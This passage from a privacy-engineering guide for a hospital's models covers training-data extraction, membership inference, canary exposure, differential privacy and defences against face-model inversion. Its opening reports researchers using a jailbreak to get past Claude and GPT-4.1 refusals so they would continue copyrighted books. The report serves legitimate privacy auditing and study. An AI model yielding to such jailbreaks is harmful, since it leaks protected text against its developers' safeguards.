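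Ahmed and colleagues then tested four commercial models through their ordinary APIs in August and September 2025. They supplied the opening of a book and, if the model continued it correctly, kept asking for more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so they used a jailbreak, a prompt altered to get round refusals. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued the text without one. When calculating the share of a book recovered, they counted only nearly exact blocks of at least 100 words, in the right order.

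These are the results for the first Harry Potter book. The dollar figures cover only the requests for more text.

| Model | Study | What counted | Share of book | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Cooper and colleagues | 50-token passages with p_z of at least 1% | 90.89% | Part of the 394 days |
| Llama 1 65B | Cooper and colleagues | The same | 25.48% | Part of the 394 days |
| Pythia 12B | Cooper and colleagues | The same | 0.40% | Part of the 394 days |
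| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Ahmed and colleagues | Nearly exact blocks of 100 words or more | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Ahmed and colleagues | The same | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | Ahmed and colleagues | The same | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | Ahmed and colleagues | The same | 4.0% | $1.37 |

The commercial models in the table can't be ranked by risk, because each ran with different settings. GPT-4.1's figure is low because the model refused to continue at the end of the first chapter, which doesn't show that the rest of the text is missing from its weights. The hospital should therefore test its model with refusals and output filters switched off, and assess separately how much protection those safeguards add.

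Results for a famous book are also a poor guide to how much of a discharge letter can be extracted. Copies and quotations of Harry Potter are all over the internet, and most of the experiments on commercial models recovered 10% of a book or less. *Sandman Slim*, a less popular novel, was less than 0.4% extractable from every open model that Cooper and colleagues tested. The variation between texts is still relevant to the hospital, because an average extraction rate of 0.6%, which would sound reassuring to its board, could include a few patients whose letters can be extracted in full.

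### The dispute over membership inference

Membership inference on language models is harder than several studies suggested when they reported an AUC of about 0.8. AUC is the chance that a test scores a random training text higher than a random other text, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Many of these results came from test sets split by date. WikiMIA, a widely used one, took Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training texts and articles from after 2023 as the others.

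Articles from 2023 differ from older ones in vocabulary and subject, so a test can separate them without measuring anything about the model. Das and colleagues demonstrated this with a classifier that used only which words each article contained. It caught 94.7% of the training articles at a false-positive rate of 5%, far better than the best published attack on the same set, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) recount in *CheckMIABench*. Removing duplicates from only one side of the split causes a similar problem, and a word-counting classifier reached an AUC of 0.86 on some test sets built that way.

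Wang and colleagues avoided both problems by using a copy of a model saved partway through training. Developers shuffle the training data beforehand, so the texts already used and those not yet used come from the same mix. On Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights, six published attacks scored between 0.487 and 0.513, no better than guessing.

*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 attacks on models with up to 32 billion weights, using training texts and other texts matched by wording and, where possible, by date and quality. The best attack had an average score of 0.68. Deliberately mismatching the two groups changed scores by as much as 0.42, more than enough to make a useless attack look excellent.

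Most of these attacks used little compute, so a stronger attack might have done better. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models to run LiRA on language models with up to 1 billion weights. LiRA clearly beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 under typical conditions, where a model sees each text once. When they trained one model for ten passes over the same data, the AUC rose from 0.573 to 0.797.

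Fine-tuning is closer to that last case, and the attacks work on fine-tuned models. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, compare the fine-tuned model's loss on each token with that of the original model. Averaging the differences over a whole text works poorly because a few technical terms dominate the average. Fine-tuning makes these terms much easier to predict, and they occur in both training texts and other texts. Their attack instead slides a short window along the text and checks which model has the lower loss at each position. Each position counts as one vote, so no single term can outweigh the rest. Across 11 datasets, the attack averaged an AUC of 0.839 and identified 14.6% of training texts at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 5.2% for the best earlier attack.

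The near-chance results on large general models therefore do little to reassure the hospital. But the attack needs the loss on every token, which an API may not return, and the text of the letter. Anyone who holds a genuine discharge letter already knows the person was a patient. An outsider would gain most by confirming that a leaked or partly guessed letter is real. For the hospital, the attack is mainly useful as a sensitive test of whether the model has retained training text.

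Membership inference can't replace an extraction test. In one of the Hayes and Shumailov experiments, 713 of the 1,000 texts that LiRA, a membership inference attack, flagged most strongly were training texts. Even the easiest of those to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

### Planting canaries and computing exposure

A canary is an invented record containing a random secret, which the tester adds to the training data. Since the secret is random, a model that finds it unusually likely must have learned it from that record. *Secrets Everywhere* (2026) credits Carlini and colleagues' work of 2019 with the usual measure, exposure:

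exposure = log₂|R| − log₂(rank)

R is the set of all possible secrets of the same format, and the rank is the true secret's place when the model orders them from most to least likely.

Suppose the hospital writes a discharge letter for a patient who doesn't exist and gives her a random nine-digit record number, one of 10⁹ possibilities. Once the model has trained on the letter, the tester supplies the text up to the number and ranks every candidate by the sum of its digits' log-probabilities. If the true number ranks 1,000th, its exposure is log₂(10⁹/1,000), or about 20 bits. Someone trying numbers in that order would reach it on the 1,000th guess, while random guessing would take about 500 million guesses on average. The maximum exposure, for a number ranked first, is about 30 bits. A number that the model never saw typically scores about 1 bit and has a one-in-a-million chance of reaching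 20.

Scoring a billion candidates for every canary is slow, so testers often rank the secret against a random sample, which limits the exposure they can measure. With 20,000 candidates, the canary above would almost certainly rank first but score only 14.3 bits, the maximum for that sample size. In a small computer security example, *Decomposing Memorization Reduction in Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning of SLMs for CSIRTs* (2026) adds 20 canaries, ten copies of each, to 3,000 real records and ranks each canary against 100 similar variants. That caps exposure at 6.7 bits, which is enough to detect memorisation but not to show how severe it is.

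The design of the canaries can greatly change the test's result. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 20-billion-weight model to sort bank customers' questions. Each canary had a four-digit code in the answer the model was trained to give. When the customer's message also contained the code, median exposure stayed below 1.2 bits even after 64 appearances, because the model learned to copy the code from the message. When the researchers blanked out the code in the message, median exposure reached the maximum of 13.3 bits within 16 appearances.

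If the hospital trains its model to turn a doctor's notes into a letter, a record number that appears in both is much safer than one that appears only in the letter. The canaries have to follow the real format, because a tester who put them in both when real numbers appear only in the letters would get a falsely reassuring result.

Other canaries in the training data also affect a canary's exposure. In the same banking task, canaries that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.4 bits when all the canaries appeared four times, and 13.3 bits when the data also included canaries that appeared more often. Later appearances raised exposure when the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) was constant, but tended to lower it when the rate fell during training. Wei and colleagues recommend placing sensitive data early, but their evidence comes from training models from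 scratch, so the advice may not apply to the hospital's fine-tuning.

Exposure is a ranking, so a secret can rank first even if the model never writes it out. Schwarzschild and colleagues also caution that, although random codes may be fair stand-ins for identification numbers, facts about a person may behave differently. To cover diagnoses and histories, the hospital needs canaries that read like whole letters. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) uses a language model to write such canaries, with settings that favour unusual output. Staff can inspect them freely because they describe no real patient.

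### A release test for the letters model

As with the face classifier, the limits here are matters of judgement. Before training, the group should set aside a random tenth of its patients, with all their letters. A split by date would repeat the WikiMIA mistake, and a split by letter would put some patients in both the training and held-out sets.

Next the group adds 200 canary letters, one copy each, spread evenly through the training data, and ranks each canary's record number against 100,000 random ones. The release fails if any canary's number has two or fewer random ones ranked above it, which corresponds to an exposure of at least 15 bits. Chance alone would cause this in fewer than one test in 100. The release also fails if the median exposure exceeds 1.5 bits, which is very unlikely unless the model has learned something about many of the canaries. Some patients have several letters,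 so the group should train a second model with canaries that appear two, four and eight times. Keeping these out of the release model stops them from raising the exposure of the single-copy canaries.

For the real letters, the group computes p_z along every letter with a sliding window, using openings of 50 tokens and of several hundred. The limit on p_z depends on how many requests an attacker can make. If the service allows 10,000 a month, an attacker who uses them all has a 10% chance of extracting a passage with a p_z of about 1 in 95,000. Many harmless passages will exceed the limit because every letter contains the same standard phrases. The letters of the patients set aside show how common this is. Staff then need to read only the passages that exceed the limit and contain something specific to one patient, and a single confirmed case should block the release. The opening must not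 contain the patient-specific detail, or the model may only be copying it.

The group should also generate a few million tokens from general prompts and search them for names, record numbers and long matches with the letters. Finally, it should run the window-based attack on the training letters and on those set aside. A detection rate well above 1% at a false-positive rate of 1% means that the model responds differently to letters it was trained on, even if none can be extracted yet.

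If the model fails, the group can use the p_z values to decide which letters to remove or rewrite first. The canary experiments suggest that changing some records can alter how well a model memorises others, so the group has to repeat the whole test on the retrained model.

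## Training a model that retains less about individuals

If a model fails its release test, the hospital group can change the training data or the training method. Leaving details out of the data takes the least work, and removing repeated records takes more. Training with differential privacy takes the most work, but it is the only one of the three that puts a mathematical limit on how much the model can leak.

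### Leaving data out

A model can't leak a detail that never influenced its weights. The letters model doesn't need names, addresses or record numbers to learn how doctors write. The group can replace them with placeholders before training, and an ordinary program can fill in the real values after the model writes a letter.

Removing names doesn't make the letters anonymous. A rare diagnosis, an admission date and the name of a village may together identify a patient, and software that removes names will miss some. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies for the view that simple anonymisation protects too little. Google filtered certain personal information out of the training data for VaultGemma, a language model it released in 2025, and still trained the model with differential privacy.

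The group could keep the enrolled photographs out of the face model's training. A network trained on public photographs can turn any face into a list of numbers, with similar lists for two pictures of the same person. The hospital would store lists for its 1,000 people, and the service would return the name of the person whose list matched most closely. Someone who copied only the weights would learn nothing about the enrolled people. The stored lists would need as much protection as the photographs, though, because an attacker may be able to reconstruct a face from one. A public user could still search for an image that matches an enrolled person.

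### Removing duplicates

Repetition makes a language model more likely to memorise a text. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, measured how much repetition memorisation takes during fine-tuning. They added 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each preceded by lead-up text, to 75,000 training examples. Each address or number appeared 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 times in the data, and training passed over the data three times. They then gave the model the lead-up text and checked whether the address or number appeared in its answer.

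Gemma-2-2B, an open model with about 2 billion weights, revealed 46.9% of the secrets that appeared five times and 88.1% of those that appeared ten times. Each group contained different secrets, so Noor and colleagues also tested the same 50 secrets at each number of copies. The model revealed none of them after one copy, 36% after five and 90% after ten. Gemma-3-1B revealed almost none of the secrets that appeared up to ten times, but 61.7% of those that appeared 50 times. A number of copies that is safe for one model may therefore be unsafe for another.

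Removing identical letters is easy, and the group should also look for near-copies, such as a draft and its final version. A patient admitted ten times has ten different letters that may all contain her address and medical history. Removing duplicates doesn't remove this repetition, so the group should also limit how many letters it uses from each patient. The figures for Gemma-2-2B may overstate the risk from such repetition, because exactly the same text preceded each planted secret every time it appeared, while a patient's letters vary.

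The group can't rely on membership scores to find the letters that most need removing. Among the secrets in the training data, the window-based membership attack predicted which ones the model would reveal barely better than guessing (an AUC of 0.544). Canary exposure did somewhat better, with an AUC of 0.689.

### The guarantee

Differential privacy compares two runs of the same training process, one with a particular record and one without it. The process involves random choices, so each run could produce many different models. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, use the standard definition. A training process M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

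Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

S can be any set of models, such as "models that give this photograph a score above 0.98" or "models that complete this sentence with her diagnosis". With the record included, the probability that training produces a model in S is at most e^ε times the probability without it, plus δ. The same bound holds with D and D′ exchanged. The factor e^ε is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1 and about 7.4 at ε = 2. If ε and δ were both zero, no record would affect the model, so it would learn nothing.

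The extra term δ allows for rare outcomes in which the factor e^ε doesn't hold. Abadi and colleagues recommend keeping it below one divided by the number of records. This is because a process can satisfy the definition, even with ε = 0, if it publishes each record in full with probability δ and otherwise ignores its data. With 30,000 photographs and a δ of 1/30,000, such a process would publish one photograph on average.

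The guarantee doesn't depend on what the attacker already knows. *SoK* (2026), a survey of private collaborative learning, notes that further processing of the finished model can't weaken the guarantee either. The hospital could therefore use a privately trained model to write artificial letters and train other models on those without any further loss of privacy, provided it didn't use the real letters again.

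### Clipping, noise and accounting

Adding noise to the finished weights would be simpler, but nobody has a tight estimate of how far one record can move them. The noise would have to cover the worst case, and it would ruin the model. Abadi and colleagues instead limit each record's influence at every step of training. Their method, DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), repeats these steps:

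1. **Sample.** The program includes each of the N training examples with probability q, so a batch contains L = qN examples on average. With 30,000 photographs and a q of 1%, that is 300.
2. **Compute separate gradients.** For each example i in the batch, the program computes a gradient gᵢ, the direction in which to change the weights to reduce the error on that example. Ordinary training needs only one gradient for the whole batch, so this step adds memory use and computing time.
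3. **Clip.** The program replaces gᵢ with gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C), where ‖gᵢ‖ is the gradient's length and C is a fixed limit. If C is 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to length 1, and one of length 0.4 stays as it is.
4. **Add noise.** The program adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise from a bell curve with standard deviation σC to every number in the total, and divides by L.
5. **Update.** It changes the weights a little in the resulting direction.

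After clipping, one photograph can change the summed gradient by at most C, however unusual it is. The added noise is proportional to C, so it hides whether the photograph was in the batch. Dividing the noisy sum by the batch size L leaves less noise in the average as the batch grows, which is why private training works best with very large batches.

Every update reveals a little more about the data, and a program called a privacy accountant adds up the total. For suitable settings, Abadi and colleagues proved that ε grows in proportion to q√T, where T is the number of updates. Training for four times as long therefore roughly doubles ε. In their example, q is 1%, σ is 4, δ is 10⁻⁵ and training runs for 10,000 updates, or 100 passes over the data. Their accounting method gives an ε of about 1.26, while the best earlier method gave 9.34 for the same training with the same noise. The lower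 figure came from a better proof, so the group needs to know which accounting method a vendor used before it compares values of ε.

### What an attacker can still do

The definition leads directly to a limit on membership inference. Let S be the set of models for which an attacker declares "this photograph was in the training data". If the photograph was there, the chance of landing in S is the attack's true-positive rate. If it wasn't, the chance is the false-positive rate. Therefore

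true-positive rate ≤ e^ε · false-positive rate + δ

At ε = 2 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, no attack can identify more than about 0.74% of training-set members, regardless of the attacker's computing power. The face classifier's release test allows a detection rate of up to 1% at that false-positive rate, so an ε of up to 2.3 for each photograph would guarantee a pass, apart from sampling error.

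Differential privacy also limits extraction. Suppose one letter contains a random nine-digit record number that appears nowhere else. Someone using a model that was not trained on the letter has a one-in-a-billion chance of guessing the number in one try. Training on the letter with (ε, δ)-differential privacy raises that chance to at most e^ε in a billion, plus δ.

| ε | Most members an attack can catch at a 0.1% false-positive rate | Best chance of guessing the number in one attempt |
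|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 2.7 in a billion |
| 2 | 0.74% | 7.4 in a billion |
| 3 | 2.0% | 20 in a billion |
| 5 | 15% | 150 in a billion |
| 8 | Practically all | 3,000 in a billion |

The table leaves out δ, which hardly affects the middle column but can dominate the last one. With a δ of 10⁻⁵, the guarantee allows a 1 in 100,000 chance of guessing the number, whatever ε is, so δ has to be far smaller for secrets of this kind.

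An ε of 8 gives almost no guarantee against membership inference, but it can still strictly limit the extraction of long random numbers. It gives much less protection to a diagnosis, which an attacker might guess correctly one time in 20 without the model. According to *Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training* (2025), earlier researchers proved specific upper limits on the chance of reconstructing an example after private training, and found an attack whose success rate comes close to those limits.

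Organisations choose quite different values of ε. The blog *Ted is writing things*, which lists real uses of differential privacy, reports values from 0.69 to 10.61, depending on the language, for the next-word prediction models in Google's Gboard keyboard.

### Auditing a claimed ε

Turning the inequality round gives a way to check a model:

ε ≥ ln((true-positive rate − δ) / false-positive rate)

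If an attack identifies 5% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, ε must be at least ln 50, or about 3.9. A vendor who had promised an ε of 2 would have made a mistake. One plausible mistake is to clip the batch's average gradient instead of each example's, because clipping the average doesn't limit what any single example contributes. Abadi and colleagues note that developers often clip the average for reasons unrelated to privacy.

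The calculation must allow for chance. If the audit produces 15 wrong flags, the most the release test allows, the true average could be almost 25. If 15,000 training photographs yield 750 correct flags, the true rate could be as low as 4.65%. Combining these two limits, and treating the photographs as independent, gives an ε of at least 3.3 with 95% confidence.

An audit can disprove a claimed ε but can't confirm it, because a weak attack might give a lower bound of 0.5 for a model whose actual ε is 20. Only the proof and a correct program support the claimed value, so the group should ask for the clipping limit, noise level, sampling method, number of updates and accounting method as well as ε.

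### One photograph or one person

Differential privacy protects individual records, and the people who apply it decide what counts as a record. If a record is one photograph, the limit applies to the difference between a model trained on all 30 pictures of a woman and one trained on 29. This does little to protect her, because the other 29 show the same face. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) warns that protecting each example separately may fail when one person's examples share features.

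The usual rule for groups multiplies ε by the number of records. Thirty photographs of the woman, each protected at ε = 1, therefore give her only ε = 30, and e³⁰ is about ten trillion. δ grows too. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) refers to a rule that multiplies δ by (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1) for k records. With 30 photographs at ε = 1, the factor is about six trillion, so a δ of 10⁻⁵ for each photograph becomes a number far above 1. The inequality then holds for any process, so it guarantees her no privacy. Tighter rules exist for DP-SGD, but face data needs protection set per person rather than per photograph.

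Chua and colleagues compared two ways to train language models with a privacy guarantee that covers all of a person's records. One limits each person to k records and adds enough noise to cover all k. The other samples people instead of records, averages the gradients from each person's records, and clips that average. They used emails from Enron, a collapsed energy company, counting each sender as one person. Half the senders had at most two emails in the training set, but one had 5,049. Ordinary protection for each email would have given that sender by far the weakest guarantee.

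The best k depended on how strict the guarantee was. At ε = 1, five emails per sender gave better results than two or ten, while at ε = 8, ten was best. Extra emails add useful variety but require more noise. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a practical guide to private synthetic data, notes that using one record per person lets developers keep the standard method unchanged. For the letters model, the group could start with one letter per patient, then test whether adding more helps.

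Even patient-level protection doesn't cover everyone mentioned in the letters. One patient's letter may mention her brother's illness, and removing all of the brother's own letters would leave that sentence in place. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) argues that this problem is common to language in general, because several people may write about the same secret and nobody can clearly define where it begins and ends. The group therefore has to remove details about relatives before training.

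Strong differential privacy for each person would prevent the face classifier from doing its job, because it limits how much a person's photographs can affect anything the model does, including recognising that person. A model trained without a woman's photographs would name her correctly in a new picture about one time in 1,000, by chance. At ε = 2 per person, a model trained with them could do so at most 0.74% of the time. Recognising her 90% of the time would require an ε of at least 6.8, at which an attacker could identify up to 90% of the training set's members with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Differential privacy suits the letters model much better, because the way doctors phrase letters is common to thousands of patients.

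### The cost in accuracy and computing

Noor and colleagues trained each model in three ways: normally, with clipping only, and with clipping and noise at ε = 5. The table shows the smallest number of copies they tested at which the model output at least half the planted secrets. It also gives accuracy on MNLI, a test in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. MNLI has three possible answers, so guessing scores about 33%.

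| Model | Copies, normal training | Copies, clipping only | Copies, clipping and noise | MNLI accuracy, normal → private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10 | 50 | Not reached | 78.8% → 47.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10 | 20 | Not reached | 86.5% → 73.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 50 | 50 | Not reached | 74.6% → 58.0% |
| VaultGemma-1B | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached | 54.1% → 32.4% |

Clipping reduced accuracy only slightly, but it doesn't reliably protect secrets on its own. With 50 copies of each secret, clipping raised the share extracted from Gemma-3-1B from 61.7% to 83.3%, and every secret was extracted from LLaMA-3.2-1B. When noise was added, no secrets were extracted in 9,600 trials. This is better protection than the formal guarantee provides, because the guarantee covers each copy separately and is therefore very weak for a secret with 50 copies. Noor and colleagues tried only greedy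 decoding and ten random samples per secret, so an attacker who can make thousands of requests might do better.

Values of ε of 3, 5 and 8 all prevented extraction in these tests. A hospital worried mainly about extraction therefore has reason to try a looser guarantee if a strict one makes the letters unusable. The results are not a good reason to loosen the guarantee when membership in the training data is itself sensitive, as it is for patients, because a stronger attack could exploit the looser limit.

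Protecting each person rather than each record also worsens a model's predictions. Chua and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The small GPT-2 model they fine-tuned on five Enron emails per sender scored 19.88 without privacy protection, 28.74 at ε = 8, and 34.26 at the stricter ε = 1.

Google's VaultGemma shows how much computation private training takes when developers apply it from the beginning. *VaultGemma* (2025), a technical report by the VaultGemma Team, describes a model with 1 billion weights and a privacy guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Training used 2,048 of Google's TPU chips and 100,000 updates, with an average batch of 517,989 sequences of 1,024 tokens. In total, it processed about 53 trillion tokens, roughly four times the size of the dataset. In Google's announcement, also titled *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025)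 advise developers who train privately to use a much smaller model and a much larger batch than they otherwise would.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B, not private | GPT-2 1.5B, not private |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easier school science questions) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

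Google says VaultGemma is about as useful overall as ordinary models from five years earlier. In return, the team detected no memorised text when it prompted the model with the openings of about a million training samples, though it did detect some in every earlier Gemma model it compared.

VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence at a time, not one person or one document. Google sampled some documents up to seven times, and each copy counts separately. Sinha and McKenna explain that the model retains essentially nothing about a fact that appears in only one sequence, but can generally state one that appears in many. They recommend protection for each user where it is clear which data belongs to whom, as in a hospital.

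Starting from a private model doesn't protect data added later, either. When Noor and colleagues fine-tuned VaultGemma normally, it revealed 45.8% of the secrets that appeared 50 times. For the letters, private fine-tuning therefore matters more than a private starting model. The group can use JAX Privacy, the open-source library behind VaultGemma, which *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) presents as a tool for fine-tuning on an organisation's own data.

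Private training can also make a model state more falsehoods. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-weight model, on Wikipedia articles and had it write articles from their titles. On AI topics too recent for its original training data, an automatic checker found support for 37.7% of its claims after normal fine-tuning, 33.8% after private fine-tuning at ε = 16, and 31.6% at ε = 8. The original model scored 32.9% without seeing the articles. Human judges also found more unsupported claims from the private model. The differences were smaller on science topics, and private fine-tuning had no significant effect on what the model already knew.

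Ramesh and colleagues suggest that the noise spreads probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones. In a separate experiment, they trained the older GPT-2 model on invented facts for 15 passes. At ε = 13 or below, the model failed to learn even facts that appeared 60 times in each pass.

The hospital doesn't want the model to learn any individual patient's diagnosis, but it would be dangerous for the model to invent one. The hospital's model will receive the doctor's notes with each request, so it has less need to recall facts than the models in these experiments. The experiments didn't test whether private training makes a model less faithful to the notes it is given, so the group will have to check that with its own doctors.

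Perplexity is not a reliable measure of whether private training has made a model worse. *LLM-CEG* (2026) reports that private training appeared to improve DistilGPT-2, a small model fine-tuned on 300 short sentences from patient records. Perplexity on general text was 179.91 after normal training and between 119 and 122 after private training. With so few sentences, the normal model had overfitted, and stopping its training earlier might have helped just as much. Ramesh and colleagues found that private models often had better perplexity than the normal one on science topics while getting more facts wrong.

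### Defences aimed only at inversion

If the group insists on training the face classifier on enrolled people, it can use defences that make reconstruction harder but come with no guarantee. One approach limits how much the model's internal features reveal about the photograph. Zhou and colleagues describe the general method, which adds a penalty to the training loss:

total loss = classification loss + β · I(x; h)

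Here x is the photograph and h is the model's internal summary of it. I(x; h) is their mutual information, a measure of how much one reveals about the other, and β sets the strength of the penalty. MID and BiDO both take this approach, and both have to preserve the information that distinguishes one enrolled person from the other 999. An attacker can use much of that information to reconstruct that person's face.

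Negative label smoothing (NegLS) trains the classifier towards targets slightly above 1 for the right name and slightly below 0 for the rest, which weakens the gradients that an attacker follows. Smith and colleagues plotted these gradients as images and found that they still clearly showed the eyes, nose and mouth, information that the standard attack had failed to use.

With transfer learning, developers train the whole network on public faces, then freeze the early layers and train only the deeper ones on the hospital's photographs of enrolled people. The early layers hold no information about those photographs, but the deeper layers still hold some.

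None of these defences fully withstood the adapted attacks. Transfer learning and negative label smoothing held up best, and each still reduced successful reconstructions by roughly a quarter to a half compared with no defence. Only the research tool AT-AT resisted the attacks on both datasets without a large loss of accuracy, but its classifier is too easy to fool for a hospital that identifies people by their faces.

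Smith and colleagues leave open whether any practical defence can prevent reconstruction without making a classifier easier to fool. Until someone finds such a defence, the group would do better to train its face network on public photographs and guard the stored lists. If it trains on enrolled faces, transfer learning is a reasonable addition. It lowers reconstruction rates, but they remain far above the release test's limit of zero recognised people.

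## Limiting what the service answers, and to whom

The hospital group can make a finished model leak less without retraining it by limiting what the API returns and how many requests each person may send. These limits reduce what each request reveals and slow attacks made through the service, but they don't affect anyone who copies the weights file and runs the model elsewhere.

| Control | What an attacker loses | What honest users lose | What still works |
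|---|---|---|---|
| Return a label without scores | The number that shows whether a change brought an image closer to the target | Any sign that the classifier was unsure | Label-only inversion |
| Round the scores | Small changes in a score | Little, unless two names are nearly tied | Label-only inversion |
| Return only the top few scores | The target's score while other names rank higher | The full ranking | Starting from an image that already ranks the target near the top |
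| Add random noise to the scores | The exact score | Consistent answers, and accuracy if the noise changes the top name | Repeating a query and averaging the answers |
| Withhold token probabilities | The loss on each token, which strong membership attacks need | A way to spot doubtful passages | Sampling many answers; token biases, if the API accepts them |
| Block verbatim matches | Word-for-word training text | Some harmless standard phrases | Near-copies |

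The nurse's tablet needs only a name, so there is little reason for the face service to return scores. The nurse does need to know when a match is uncertain, but the server can return "no match" whenever the top score falls below a threshold. Going by the query counts for Li's and Kahla's attacks, withholding scores raises the number of queries needed to reconstruct one face from 3,500 to between 10,000 and 16,000, which slows an attacker by a factor of three to five.

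Rounding the scores protects less than removing them, since anyone who has rounded scores also has the label. Rounding can still defeat a careless attack. If a face classifier has 1,000 names and rounds scores to the nearest 0.05, nearly every score becomes zero, and an attacker sees no progress until the target's score reaches 0.025. The attacker can avoid this problem by starting from a face that the classifier already labels with the target's name.

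An attacker can average out random noise by repeating a query. If the server adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each answer, sending the same image 100 times and averaging the answers reduces the standard deviation to 0.005. The server could reuse the same noise whenever it receives the same image, but the attacker can then get fresh noise by changing one pixel slightly in each copy.

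### Noise chosen to mislead an attacker

Some defences choose the noise deliberately. MemGuard, which Jinyuan Jia and colleagues published in 2019, altered the confidence scores so that an attacker's classifier would misjudge whether a record was in the training data, but it never changed the predicted label. In 2021, Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues bypassed MemGuard in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* by using only the labels. They sent slightly altered copies of a record and checked how often the label stayed the same, because models tend to keep the same label over a wider range of changes around records they trained on.

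Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Neural Network Model Inversion Attacks via Data Poisoning*, used deliberate noise against reconstruction. In the attack they consider, someone sends many public photographs to a classifier, records the scores, and trains an inversion model to turn scores back into photographs. The service supplies half of that training data, so it can spoil it. The defence starts with a small random change to each set of scores and adjusts it to minimise

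1 − cos(g_d, g_p)

Here g_p is the gradient that the altered scores would produce when the attacker trains on them, and g_d is the gradient that would make reconstructions of the private photographs worse. The more closely the two gradients align, the more the attacker's own training damages the inversion model. The defender doesn't have the attacker's model, so it uses a stand-in model to compute both gradients.

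On a classifier for 100 people from FaceScrub, the defence cut attack accuracy from 32.3% to 5.1%. The classifier's accuracy stayed at 94.8%, and each answer took about 10 milliseconds longer. The result depended on how well the stand-in matched the attacker's model. When the attacker's network had six blocks of layers and the stand-in had five, attack accuracy was 20.5%. Against a diffusion model, a quite different kind of image generator, the defence only lowered attack accuracy on handwritten digits from 79.3% to 68.6%.

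Zhou and colleagues argue that knowing about the defence helps an attacker little, because every answer contains the noise and there are no clean scores to compare it with. But label-only attacks ignore the scores and receive the same labels as before, so for the face service this defence protects no better than removing the scores would.

### A vote over noisy copies

Label-only inversion works by finding where a small change to the input changes the label. In *Robust Privacy*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to hide those places without retraining the model. The server makes N copies of each photograph it receives, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs the classifier on each copy, and returns the most common label. A small change to the photograph then rarely changes the label returned.

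The method comes from research on making classifiers harder to fool, and it has a provable part. With a chosen level of confidence, every image within a distance R of the photograph gets the same name, where

R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

In this formula, p_A is a lower limit on how often noisy copies get the winning name, p_B is an upper limit on how often they get the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If the confidence is 99%, someone who sees the answer and guesses which of two images within that distance produced it will be right at most 50.5% of the time.

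This guarantee is small for photographs. Suppose σ is 0.05 and all of 100 noisy copies get the same name. This shows only that p_A is at least 95.5%, with 99% confidence, so R is about 0.085. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 values, each between 0 and 1. A change of size R spread evenly over them alters each by less than 0.001, which nobody could see. The guarantee also applies only to the photograph that someone sends, not to the ones the model trained on, so any protection against inversion has to be shown by experiment.

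Jin and colleagues ran Kahla's label-only attack against 100 of the 1,000 people in a CelebA classifier, with each answer decided by a vote over 100 noisy copies. They compared voting with returning a random wrong name some of the time and with training the classifier with differential privacy.

| Defence | Classifier accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 73% |
| Vote, σ = 0.03 | 100% | 44% |
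| Vote, σ = 0.05 | 98.4% | 21% |
| Vote, σ = 0.06 | 95.0% | 17% |
| Vote, σ = 0.08 | 81.6% | 8% |
| Random wrong name 5% of the time | 95.4% | 71% |
| Differentially private training, least noise | 97.3% | 44% |
| Differentially private training, more noise | 61.7% | 17% |

At σ = 0.1 the attack succeeded only 4% of the time, but accuracy fell further. The comparison with private training proves little, because ε in those runs was between 3 million and 115 million, too high to give a meaningful privacy guarantee. The accuracy figures also look too high. The undefended model classified all 1,000 test photographs correctly, while the undefended CelebA classifier that Smith and colleagues tested was 84.5% accurate on new photographs. The vote may reduce accuracy on ordinary photographs more than the table suggests.

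Each answer takes 100 runs of the model, which adds computing time. At σ = 0.08, using ten copies instead of 100 lowered accuracy to 78.3% and raised attack success to 12%.

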